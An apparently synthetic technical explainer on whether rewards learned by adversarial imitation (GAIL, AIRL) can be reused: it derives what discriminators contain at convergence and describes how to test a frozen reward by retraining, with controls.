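# Can the reward learned by adversarial imitation be reused?

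## Adversarial imitation and what reusing its reward means

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Adversarial imitation trains a policy, which chooses actions, against a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a piece of behaviour came from the expert or the policy. The discriminator's output serves as the policy's reward. Often only the policy is needed once training ends. But a reward could in principle be used to train other policies in other environments, which a policy cannot do. Researchers disagree about whether a discriminator's reward can be reused in this way.

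### Policies, returns and demonstrations

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in a state s (for a simulated robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are called the dynamics. A reward function r assigns a number to each step.

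A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The return of one run, or trajectory, is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards usually count for less. Reinforcement learning means searching by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives these definitions in full.

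In imitation learning, the learner receives no reward, only demonstrations, which are trajectories of the expert's states and actions. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. With little data this tends to fail, because small errors lead the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no demonstrated actions to copy.

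Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. As *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) points out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. The most popular way to narrow the choice, maximum causal entropy, models the expert as maximising return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how randomly it acts. An occasional bad action in the demonstrations can then be treated as random.

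In most of the experiments on simulated robots, the expert is a trained policy rather than a person. Researchers train the policy on a known reward, record its behavior, and hide the reward from the learner. They later use this hidden "true reward" for scoring.

### The GAIL loop

Classical inverse reinforcement learning is expensive, since it solves a whole reinforcement learning problem each time the reward estimate changes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants the expert's behaviour should pay for that. Their method, GAIL, goes round a cheaper loop:

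1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator D(s,a), so that its output rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the policy's fresh ones.
3. Convert D's output on each of the policy's pairs into a number, and treat that number as the reward.
4. Improve the policy slightly against this reward. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy's action probabilities can move in one update.
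5. Return to the first step with the new policy.

Adversarial imitation trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs that the expert encounters. If the policy's pairs have the same distribution, the discriminator can't tell them from the expert's. This works well for imitation. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every size of demonstration set that Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's performance. But the policy may need as many as 25 million environment steps of practice, compared with as few as 200 recorded expert steps, according to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018).

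### Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

Three conversions are in common use for the third step. With D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, and natural logarithms, they give these values:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| −log(1−D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D − log(1−D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

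Papers differ on which of these conversions GAIL uses. Arulkumaran and Lillrank list it as log D. Ho and Ermon also wrote log D, but as a cost to minimise and with the labels reversed, so their D is high for the policy. Under the usual labelling today, where D is high for the expert, their cost becomes the reward −log(1−D). The third conversion is AIRL's, though Arulkumaran and Lillrank also use it in their own version of GAIL.

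All three rewards increase with D, so they rank any two state-action pairs the same way. But their sign matters when an episode can end early, because most implementations implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the end. An always-positive reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and an always-negative one encourages it to finish quickly, whatever the demonstrations contain.

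Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. With the reward −log(1−D), the best discriminator between these two gives the step from 1 to 2 a reward of 0.69, the step to the goal 1.10, and the step back about zero. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the detour earns more than the expert's route, about 2.44 compared with 1.78.

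The opposite failure also occurs. In the experiments of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), GAIL with log D failed to learn a task with several ways for the episode to end. The reward from AIRL's conversion can be positive or negative, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily tells a poor policy from the expert, and agents often learn to end the episode early.

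Judging a reward by the policy it produced can therefore mislead. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, a fixed positive reward at every step is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour. A good imitator in such an environment is weak evidence that the discriminator's reward contains any information about the task.

### AIRL, advantage and potential shaping

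GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary neural network with no special structure. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward they could take away afterwards, and so they built the discriminator of their method, AIRL, around one:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here f is a learned function, the candidate reward, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The policy supplies this probability, so the discriminator does not have to learn it. If exp f is 0.6 for some action and the policy takes it with probability 0.2, then D is 0.75. If the policy starts taking that action more often, D falls even though f has not changed. The hope is that π accounts for what is specific to the current policy and f represents the rest.

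Substituting this D into the third conversion cancels the denominators and leaves log D − log(1−D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Training the policy on this reward amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on f with a bonus for randomness, which is again the maximum causal entropy model.

What f holds at the end is a subtler matter, and it takes two more definitions. Write V*(s) for the best expected return available from state s, and Q*(s,a) for the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

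A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, by as much as that action costs in expected return. (With an entropy bonus, Q* and V* include the bonus, and the advantage becomes the logarithm of the optimal policy's action probability.)

Potential shaping means adding a term to the reward that depends on a function Φ of the state, the potential:

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

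Over a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, because the Φ(s') added on arriving in a state is subtracted on leaving it. If the trajectory is infinite and γ is below 1, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so the optimal policy does not change. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

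The two definitions agree when the dynamics are deterministic. Then Q*(s,a) = r + γV*(s'), and the advantage is r + γV*(s') − V*(s), which is the original reward shaped with V* as its potential. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reward is convenient for learning because it already accounts for each action's long-term consequences, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

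That planning causes problems when the reward is reused elsewhere. Gleave and Toyer prove that a shaping term computed from the actual next state is harmless under any dynamics. But a reward network that takes only s and a as input has no access to the actual next state, so its shaping reflects where the action led during training. If going left at some junction led towards the goal then, the network will still give a bonus for going left there after the passage has been bricked up. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. To separate the two, they write f as g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), using h to absorb the shaping, and keep only g, which depends on the state and not the action.

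### A training signal and a finished product

The word "reward" covers two different things in this literature. One is the training signal, which changes as the discriminator learns. Ho and Ermon call their discriminator a "local cost function". A small policy step that lowers this cost moves the policy towards expert-like behaviour, and then the discriminator changes, so the next step follows a different function. The signal only has to be right about which small change to the current policy would help. Even large errors about very different behaviour do no harm until the policy gets there, and by then the discriminator will have had new data to learn from.

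Once the learned reward is frozen for reuse, adversarial training no longer corrects it. Each adversarial trainer in the open-source library imitation has one reward for training the policy inside the adversarial loop and another for use after that training ends, according to the documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*. For AIRL, the second is the reward network without its shaping term.

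Classical inverse reinforcement learning came closer to producing a reusable reward because it trained a policy to completion on each reward it proposed, which is what reuse requires. GAIL and AIRL reduce computation by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy. Sapora and colleagues observe that, as a result, a policy trained from scratch on the final reward is no longer assured of doing well.

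One might want to reuse the learned reward in three ways. The simplest is retraining, which means training a new policy from random weights on the frozen reward alone, in the source environment where the reward was learned. The reward has to do more here than it did during imitation, even though the environment is the same. The new policy starts out incompetent, and the discriminator may not have trained on such behaviour since its first updates. The reward has to guide the policy from there to competence without scoring some odd behaviour along the way above the expert's.

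Rewards are attractive mainly because of reward transfer, in which a new policy trains on the frozen reward in a target environment with different dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robotics lab that changes the mass or friction of the objects its robot handles. A reward for getting an object into a box can still apply after the friction changes, while a cloned policy is tied to the old friction.

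Sapora and colleagues make a similar case with drivers on a road network. Copying the drivers' routes would require a new policy for every destination, while a single reward over the roads works for all of them. But in addition to meeting the requirements of retraining, the reward must be free of assumptions about the old dynamics. Demonstrations from one environment don't guarantee this, because they only partly determine the reward, and the undetermined part can matter in the target environment. Villin and colleagues cite recent theory showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity, but the standard adversarial set-up has demonstrations under only one.

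The last use is to read the reward to learn what the expert wanted. This is arguably the most demanding use, because the reward must reflect the expert's goals as well as produce good behaviour when a policy maximises it. An advantage function would pass a retraining test but be nearly useless here. If a driver brakes before a crossing, the advantage function gives braking a high value at that spot but does not show whether the driver cares about pedestrians, the speed limit or the brakes.

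### Where the authors disagree

Fu and colleagues claim that AIRL recovers portable rewards and GAIL does not. They say that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because at its optimum it outputs one half for every state and action. They also report that policies retrained on AIRL's reward coped with a rearranged maze and a partly disabled four-legged robot. Others have backed this up, at least in part. The claim that AIRL's reward generalises better to changed dynamics also appears in the documentation for the imitation library. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a variant of AIRL with near-expert scores on the same kinds of transfer task.

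Later work is less favorable to AIRL. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which aims to defend the method, lists limited recovery of transferable rewards among the criticisms it often receives. Sapora and colleagues group AIRL with GAIL as methods that alternate small steps. They report that conventional algorithms consistently yield rewards that fail to produce optimal agents from scratch, even in the environment the demonstrations came from.

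These positions partly conflict. Fu and colleagues claim portability only for the version of AIRL whose reward depends on the state alone, and they report that the version whose reward also depends on the action transfers badly. A failure of "AIRL's reward" may therefore count against their claim or agree with it, depending on which version the experimenter froze. In their transfer experiments, they ran GAIL's policy in the changed environment but never retrained a policy on GAIL's reward, so the GAIL half of their claim rests on the argument about the optimum.

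## What a fully trained discriminator still contains

Fu and colleagues ruled out GAIL's discriminator as a reusable reward because, at its optimum, it outputs one half for every state and action. AIRL's discriminator does the same, so whatever AIRL retains has to be in f, the learned function used to compute the discriminator's output, rather than in the output itself.

### The best discriminator for a fixed policy

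Suppose the policy stays fixed while the discriminator trains to completion. Let ρE(s,a) be the expert's occupancy measure and ρπ(s,a) the policy's, each scaled to sum to one. Training maximises the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1−D) over the policy's pairs. If D can be any function at all, its value at one pair places no restriction on its value at another, so one can choose the best value for each pair separately. A single pair contributes

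ρE log D + ρπ log(1−D)

The derivative with respect to D is ρE/D − ρπ/(1−D), and setting it to zero gives

D*(s,a) = ρE(s,a) / (ρE(s,a) + ρπ(s,a))

If the expert visits some pair three times as often as the policy does, D* is 0.75 there. It is 1 for pairs that only the expert visits and 0 for pairs that only the policy visits. The result comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced training a generator against a discriminator, originally to produce images.

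Putting D* into AIRL's conversion cancels the denominators:

log D* − log(1−D*) = log(ρE/ρπ)

The other two conversions depend on the same ratio, because −log(1−D*) equals log(1 + ρE/ρπ) and log D* equals −log(1 + ρπ/ρE). The choice of conversion therefore affects the scale and sign of the reward but adds no information.

This reward is high for whatever the current policy does less often than the expert and low for whatever it does more often. Suppose an expert driver always signals before turning. While the policy rarely signals, signalling earns a large reward. Once the policy signals as often as the expert, the log ratio for signalling is zero, even though signalling matters as much as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that the log ratio is not a reward, and that nobody can extract the true reward from D* without further assumptions, such as that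 the reward of one particular action is already known in every state.

The average of the log ratio over the policy's own pairs is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero when the measures are equal and positive otherwise. If the discriminator keeps up with the policy, the average learned reward therefore rises towards zero as imitation improves. Meanwhile, the differences in reward between pairs shrink, and a new policy can learn only from those differences.

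### The constant reward at convergence

When the policy matches the expert, their occupancy measures are equal and the optimal discriminator D* is one half at every state-action pair they visit. The reward per step is then a constant c, which is 0.69 with −log(1−D), −0.69 with log D, and 0 with AIRL's conversion. In episodes of fixed length T, every policy earns the same return, c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), so a new policy has nothing to learn from.

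This conclusion depends on episodes having a fixed length, because the sign of the constant matters when they can end early. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms in fixed-length environments because these remove the problem.

A constant reward also gives the usual learning algorithms no direction in which to change the policy. Policy-gradient methods raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. But the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the policy's own actions, is exactly zero because the probabilities sum to one, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant.

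*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) applies this argument to the opposite case, where the discriminator separates expert and policy perfectly. D is then close to 0 on everything the policy does. If the reward is D, the policy receives nearly the same reward at every step and the policy gradient vanishes. If the reward is log D, it tends to minus infinity and the updates become arbitrary.

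The reward can instead be computed from a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(s',a')]. If Q holds the expected returns of the expert's policy, subtraction gives r. However, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that matching occupancy measures does not force a candidate Q to satisfy this equation. At most, it determines the average error in the equation over the visited pairs. If that error were +1 on half of the visits and −1 on the other half, the average would be zero, but the computed reward would be wrong by 1 on every visit.

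### Where the result stops applying

Fu and colleagues' claim about "all states and actions" is too strong. Arulkumaran and Lillrank limit it to state-action pairs that come from the expert or the policy, and *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) states the formula for D* only where at least one of the two distributions is positive. At any other pair, ρE and ρπ are both zero, so the value of D there doesn't affect the objective, and the network's output comes from extrapolation. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that a discriminator may generalise beyond the data because neural networks are smooth.

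A newly initialised policy is likely to visit states that neither the expert nor the final imitating policy visits. On a walking task, for example, it keeps falling over in the first second. By the end of the discriminator's training, the loss no longer constrains the reward for such falls, and later updates may have overwritten what the discriminator learned from them early on.

In theory, the maximum causal entropy model closes this gap. With a finite set of actions, it gives every action a positive probability in every state the expert reaches, so such an expert would eventually visit everything that any policy could reach, and D* would be one half throughout. But the number of demonstrations is finite, and Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in them.

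A discriminator trained on finite data can also memorise it. When states and actions are continuous, the same pair almost never occurs twice, so a flexible enough network can output 1 on every demonstration pair and 0 on every pair from the policy, even if the policy is an exact copy of the expert. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) describes optimal discriminators that take exactly these two values, and notes that such flat outputs cause problems in practice. The resulting reward varies, but mostly according to which points happened to be in the dataset. Arulkumaran and Lillrank penalise steep gradients in the discriminator to prevent this overfitting, and Kostrikov and colleagues use a similar penalty.

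Kostrikov and colleagues' method is another exception. To use fewer environment steps, they train the discriminator on a replay buffer, which holds experience from earlier policies as well as the latest one. The buffer's distribution then replaces ρπ in the formula for D*. Even if the latest policy matches the expert perfectly, the ratio differs from one wherever the earlier policies behaved differently, as long as their data is still in the buffer. A reward trained this way retains some contrast between expert and inexpert behaviour, but how much depends on what the buffer contains.

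Real training also stops short of the optimum. The discriminator gets a limited number of gradient steps between policy updates, and according to *Generative Adversarial Networks*, it should stay near its optimum only if the generator changes slowly enough. An image-generation experiment in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) gives evidence that real discriminators do not end up constant. The researchers froze a trained discriminator and kept training the generator against it. If the discriminator had output one half for every image, the generator would have had no gradient, and its images would have stayed the same. Instead, they became much worse, for both handwritten digits and faces.

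That experiment used images, and its generator was already well trained when the discriminator was frozen, so it is only indirect evidence about retraining a policy from scratch. But it suggests that the realistic worry about a GAIL reward differs slightly from the one Fu and colleagues gave. A frozen GAIL reward will usually still vary, because of whatever mismatch remained between the expert and the last policy, and because of finite data and extrapolation. Nothing in the training objective makes this variation a good guide for a new policy, and better imitation leaves less of the mismatch.

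### What f retains in AIRL

AIRL's discriminator is exp f / (exp f + π), so the ratio D/(1−D) is exp f(s,a) / π(a|s). At the optimum for a fixed policy, this must equal ρE(s,a)/ρπ(s,a). Each occupancy measure splits into how often the agent is in a state and how likely it is to take the action there, for instance ρE(s,a) = ρE(s)πE(a|s). Solving for f then gives

f(s,a) = log πE(a|s) + log(ρE(s)/ρπ(s))

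In AIRL, the policy's action probabilities cancel out of f because the discriminator's formula includes them separately, so f depends on the policy only through the states the policy visits. In GAIL, the action probabilities remain in the reward, so the reward for an action disappears once the policy takes it as often as the expert does.

Before convergence, this remaining dependence can be large. If the expert spends 10% of its time in a state and the policy spends 1%, f is higher by 2.30 for every action in that state. This bonus doesn't change which action looks best in that state, but it makes the state more attractive to reach. It isn't potential shaping in general, so it can change the optimal policy. An f frozen too early includes bonuses for states that one particular policy visited less often than the expert, and penalties for states it visited more often.

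When the policy matches the expert, the state ratio equals 1, so only log πE(a|s) remains. Gleave and Toyer call this the soft advantage, which is the expert's advantage with the entropy bonus included.

Unlike GAIL's constant, this f works in theory as a reward in the source environment. Suppose we train a new policy on f = log πE with an entropy bonus of the usual weight. If every state has value zero, the best policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp f, which equals πE. The value of each state is then the logarithm of the sum of πE over the actions, which is log 1 = 0, as assumed. For γ below 1 this solution is unique, so retraining returns the expert. The calculation doesn't use the dynamics, so retraining in a changed environment gives the same action probabilities, whether or not they still make sense there.

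f still contains the expert's policy in another form. If a robot's expert adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance to a preferred torque, f is a constant minus the squared distance from that torque divided by twice the variance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* likewise concludes that at convergence, f contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities.

AIRL isn't needed to obtain this f. If GAIL has converged, the log-probabilities of its final policy equal log πE, which is what AIRL's f provides at its optimum, so anyone who saved that policy could use them as a reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the equivalence further with a method called adversarial soft advantage fitting. The method's discriminator contains two policies, the generator's previous one and a learnable one. Optimising the discriminator turns the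 learnable policy into the best next generator, so the method needs no reinforcement learning step.

Like D*, the formula for f holds only where the expert or the policy visits, and it assumes the discriminator is optimal. Gleave and Toyer add that AIRL is not guaranteed in general to converge to that optimum, and that before it does, f need not be the soft advantage of any reward.

Stochastic dynamics cause a further difficulty for the version of AIRL that splits f into g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), because this expression depends on the next state but not on the action. A good and a bad action taken in the same state have different soft advantages, but if both lead to the same next state, f must be equal for both. The discriminator may then be unable to output exactly one half. Even when f does equal the soft advantage, separating out the true reward requires additional assumptions about the reward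 and the environment.

### An example with one state

One example is a task with a single state and three actions, which the expert takes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With only one state, the state ratio is always one and no planning is involved. Training on a reward r with an entropy bonus of weight 1 gives each action a probability proportional to exp r. For the log-ratio reward, exp r is πE/π, where π is the policy the discriminator last trained against.

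The table compares frozen rewards from a GAIL discriminator using AIRL's conversion, at its optimum for four different policies, with AIRL's f.

| Frozen reward | Rewards for actions 1, 2, 3 | Retrained with entropy bonus | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, last policy uniform | 0.74, −0.51, −1.20 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | always action 1 |
| GAIL, last policy 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.34, −0.41, −0.69 | 0.55, 0.26, 0.19 | always action 1 |
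| GAIL, last policy 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.13, 0.29, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.32, 0.48 | always action 3 |
| GAIL, last policy equal to the expert | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | any policy |
| AIRL's f, any last policy | −0.36, −1.61, −2.30 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | always action 1 |

Against a uniform policy, the log ratio is the expert's log-probability plus a constant, so retraining recovers the expert exactly. Of the four possible final GAIL policies in the table, the uniform policy is the worst, except perhaps on tasks where random behaviour is good enough, but it leaves the best reward. When the final policy is partway to the expert, the reward contains only the remaining difference, and retraining recovers a diluted version of the expert. When imitation succeeds completely, retraining gives the uniform policy.

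In the third row, the frozen reward misleads a new policy, which is worse than losing information. The original policy takes action 1 with probability 0.8, slightly more often than the expert, and takes action 3 too rarely. A high reward for action 3 is the right correction for that policy. But a new policy trained on the frozen reward takes action 3, the expert's least frequent action, almost half the time.

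The exact recovery of the expert in the first row depends on using AIRL's conversion rather than one of GAIL's other conversions. With −log(1−D), exp r is 1 + πE/π, and retraining from a uniform policy against the frozen reward gives 0.52, 0.27 and 0.22.

The zeros in the fourth row assume that imitation used no entropy bonus. GAIL's full objective allows one, with weight λ. Ho and Ermon's theory implies that, at the exact solution, reinforcement learning on the learned cost with the same bonus recovers the policy that imitation found. The reward therefore can't be constant, because the bonus would then pull the policy towards uniform. In the one-state task with −log(1−D), the reward must equal λ log π(a) plus a constant.

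For λ = 0.01, the imitating policy ends up very close to the expert, with probabilities of about 0.69, 0.20 and 0.10. The rewards are all roughly 0.69, and those for actions 1 and 3 differ by about 0.02. In principle, that gap is enough to recover the whole policy, but only if the new training run uses the same small λ and the discriminator's errors are well below 0.02. With an entropy weight of 1, the new policy would be almost uniform.

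### Retraining without the entropy term

Many reinforcement learning set-ups use a small entropy bonus or none. With f as the reward in the one-state task, a policy trained without the bonus always takes action 1. That may be an improvement if the expert's other actions were mistakes, but the policy no longer reproduces the expert's behaviour. Halving the entropy weight gives action probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and doubling it gives 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Neither the demonstrations nor f shows which weight suits the task.

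For GAIL's log ratio, the result depends entirely on the last policy. The reward is highest for the action with the largest ratio πE/π, which need not be the one the expert takes most often. After the slight overshoot in the third row, a policy trained without the bonus always takes the expert's rarest action.

With more than one state, training on f without the bonus can produce a policy that always takes an action the expert took less often. Suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.6, into a state where it picks evenly among four actions, and right with probability 0.4, into a state where only one action is possible. The episode ends after the second action, and γ is 1. Going left earns log 0.6 + log 0.25 = −1.90 in total, and going right earns log 0.4 + log 1 = −0.92, so the new policy always goes right.

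Whether this is a mistake depends on why the expert went left. If the expert valued randomness, as it does in the maximum causal entropy model, then it went left partly because the state there offered four options, and an agent that doesn't value randomness should go right. But if the expert simply preferred going left and had no preference among the four actions there, the new policy has avoided the better route because the expert's behaviour on it was harder to predict.

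Episodes that can end early are a problem here too. With a finite set of actions, f = log πE is never positive. The entropy bonus exactly offsets this on average when the policy follows the expert. In the one-state task, f averages −0.80 per step and the entropy is 0.80. Without the bonus, even the best action has a reward of −0.36 per step, so a policy can get a higher return by ending the episode early. With continuous actions, f is the logarithm of a probability density and can be positive. A very consistent expert can then produce the opposite bias, a reward for staying in the episode as long as possible.

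## How to test a frozen reward

In theory, a frozen GAIL reward may be flat or misleading, while AIRL's f should work in the source environment if its discriminator reached the optimum. Only an experiment can show how the reward from a particular training run behaves. The usual test is to train a new policy on the frozen reward and score that policy on the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

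The imitating policy's own score doesn't show how well a new policy would do if trained on the frozen reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested retraining on rewards learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour rather than from demonstrations. When they gave the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, its true return rose, but the true return of new policies trained on the learned reward fell.

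### Choosing what to freeze

In GAIL, the discriminator D is the only learned function besides the policy, so the experimenter freezes D and converts its output to a reward the same way as during imitation. AIRL has three candidate rewards: the full converted output f − log π, the function f, and the part g that remains after removing the shaping term γh(s') − h(s) from f.

Freezing AIRL's full output, f − log π, is a mistake. During imitation, π is the policy being trained, so the −log π term is an entropy bonus of weight 1. After freezing, π is the old policy, and the term rewards the new policy for doing whatever the old one rarely did. If the old policy matched the expert and the discriminator reached its optimum, f equals log π, so the two terms cancel for every action and AIRL's reward is as flat as GAIL's.

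The remedy is to drop −log π and give the new policy an ordinary entropy bonus, computed from its own action probabilities. A weight of 1 matches the imitation run. If the software rescales rewards, the weight must be rescaled by the same factor. Dividing f by 10 while keeping the weight at 1 has the same effect as using a weight of 10 with the original f.

The choice between f and g depends on where the new policy will train. Fu and colleagues note that shaping can speed up learning in the original environment, which favours f there. When the dynamics change, g is the better candidate because it leaves out the shaping in h. But if g takes the action as an input, it may contain shaping of its own, which remains after h is removed. If g takes only the state, it cannot represent a true reward that depends on the action. econirl's *Pre-Estimation Checks*, a documentation page for software that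 fits AIRL, notes that both actions then get the same reward and the policy collapses towards uniform.

Even in the source environment, f and g can favour different policies if episodes end early. Over an episode of T steps, shaping adds γ^T h(s_T) − h(s_0) to the return, and γ^T h(s_T) depends on where and when the episode ends. Retraining on both is worthwhile if the budget allows. If retraining in the source environment works with f but not with g, removing h lost something, perhaps only the shaping that made the reward easy to learn from.

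Another option is to average the rewards from discriminators saved at intervals during imitation. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) saved one every 5 iterations out of 500, so its frozen reward averages about 100 networks. The early discriminators were trained against incompetent policies, and a new policy will also be incompetent at first. This option requires checkpoints saved during imitation, because they can't be reconstructed from the final discriminator.

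The discriminator's loss is quick to check before freezing the reward, but easy to misread. If D = 0.5 everywhere, the loss is log 2 (0.693) when averaged over expert and policy samples, or 1.386 when the two averages are added. econirl treats a final loss well above log 2 as a sign training did not converge. But an untrained discriminator also has a loss near log 2, and for GAIL a converged loss means the reward is nearly constant on the training data.

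### Retraining and scoring

With the reward chosen, the test runs in this order:

1. Fix the reward's parameters, along with any running averages it uses to normalise its inputs.
2. Start a policy from random weights. If the algorithm also learns a value function, start that afresh too, since the old one contains what the imitation run learned about which states are good.
3. Train the policy on the frozen reward, with an entropy bonus if the reward needs one, until its score levels off.
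4. Run the final policy for many episodes and average its return under the true reward.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random seeds. Then repeat everything, including the imitation run, with further seeds.

Step 4 uses the final policy because choosing the checkpoint with the best true return would rely on information that doesn't come from the frozen reward.

A low score can mean that the reward is bad, but Gleave and colleagues point out that it can also mean the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimise a good one. Comparing the retrained and imitating policies on the frozen reward, with the same entropy bonus, can help tell these apart. If the retrained policy scores lower, the algorithm has missed a better policy and the test is inconclusive. If the retrained policy scores higher on the frozen reward but lower on the true one, the frozen reward ranks worse behaviour above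 better, and longer training is unlikely to help.

A high score can also be misleading. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent retrained on this reward goes to A, so the reward passes the test. If A can't be reached in a target environment, the same reward leads the agent to C, the user's last choice.

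Both kinds of repetition in step 5 are necessary because retraining ten times on one reward says nothing about the next reward the method would produce. Suppose scores vary between rewards with variance σ_R², and between retraining runs on the same reward with variance σ_T². With m rewards and n retraining runs on each, the average score has variance

σ_R²/m + σ_T²/(mn)

McKinney and colleagues used ten rewards in their HalfCheetah experiments and retrained five times on each. If the variance between rewards and the variance between retraining runs on the same reward are both 1, the average over those fifty runs has a variance of 0.12. With fifty retraining runs on a single reward, it would be 1.02. Other tests are smaller. Luo and colleagues, for example, used at least three seeds for each baseline.

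### Controls

A retrained policy's score means little until one knows what other rewards would have produced with the same algorithm and training budget.

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Retrain on the true reward | Whether the algorithm can learn this task at all within the budget |
| Retrain on a constant reward | How much the rule for ending episodes teaches without any learned reward |
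| Retrain on an untrained discriminator | How much an arbitrary function of state and action teaches, since random weights give outputs near 0.5 but not exactly equal |
| Retrain on an early checkpoint | Whether later adversarial training made the reward worse for a beginner |
| Policy transfer, when dynamics change | Whether retraining beats running the old policy unchanged |

The constant reward matters most in tasks that end when the robot falls. With −log(1−D) and D fixed at 0.5, the agent earns 0.69 at every step. Ignoring discounting, a robot that falls after 100 steps collects 69, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 693. That difference is enough for the agent to learn to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues ran this control on Hopper and reached a true return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. The agent beat behavioural cloning even though it had seen no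 demonstrations.

On those figures the expert earns about 3,000. A retrained policy that earns 1,500 would have half the expert's score but would have closed only a quarter of the gap between the constant reward's score and the expert's.

The constant should have the sign and typical size of the reward under test. At D = 0.5, log D is −0.69, a penalty from which the agent learns to finish quickly. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, agents trained on this penalty alone completed the simpler grid-world tasks, again without demonstrations. AIRL's conversion gives zero at D = 0.5, but a frozen f usually has a different average, so a fair control for f uses its mean over the demonstrations.

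Gleave and Toyer recommend testing in fixed-length environments, which avoids most of this. The imitation library's developers give the same advice, and by default the library stops with an error if someone trains GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. They say that in two common test tasks, MountainCar and CartPole, an algorithm needs to learn only "a single bit: the sign of the reward". They also caution that Kostrikov and colleagues' correction, which learns a reward for the state after the episode ends, lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally but doesn't remove it.

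When the dynamics change, the old policy may still work fairly well. If the retrained policy does no better than policy transfer, the reward has added nothing beyond what the old policy provided. Luo and colleagues included this comparison and also retrained in the source environment, which matters because a reward that fails in both environments may be policy dependent, in which case its failure in the target environment is not evidence of dynamics dependence.

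### Correlation and ranking

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare the learned and true rewards directly. The simplest way is to compute both returns for a set of trajectories and correlate them. A correlation of 1 means one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

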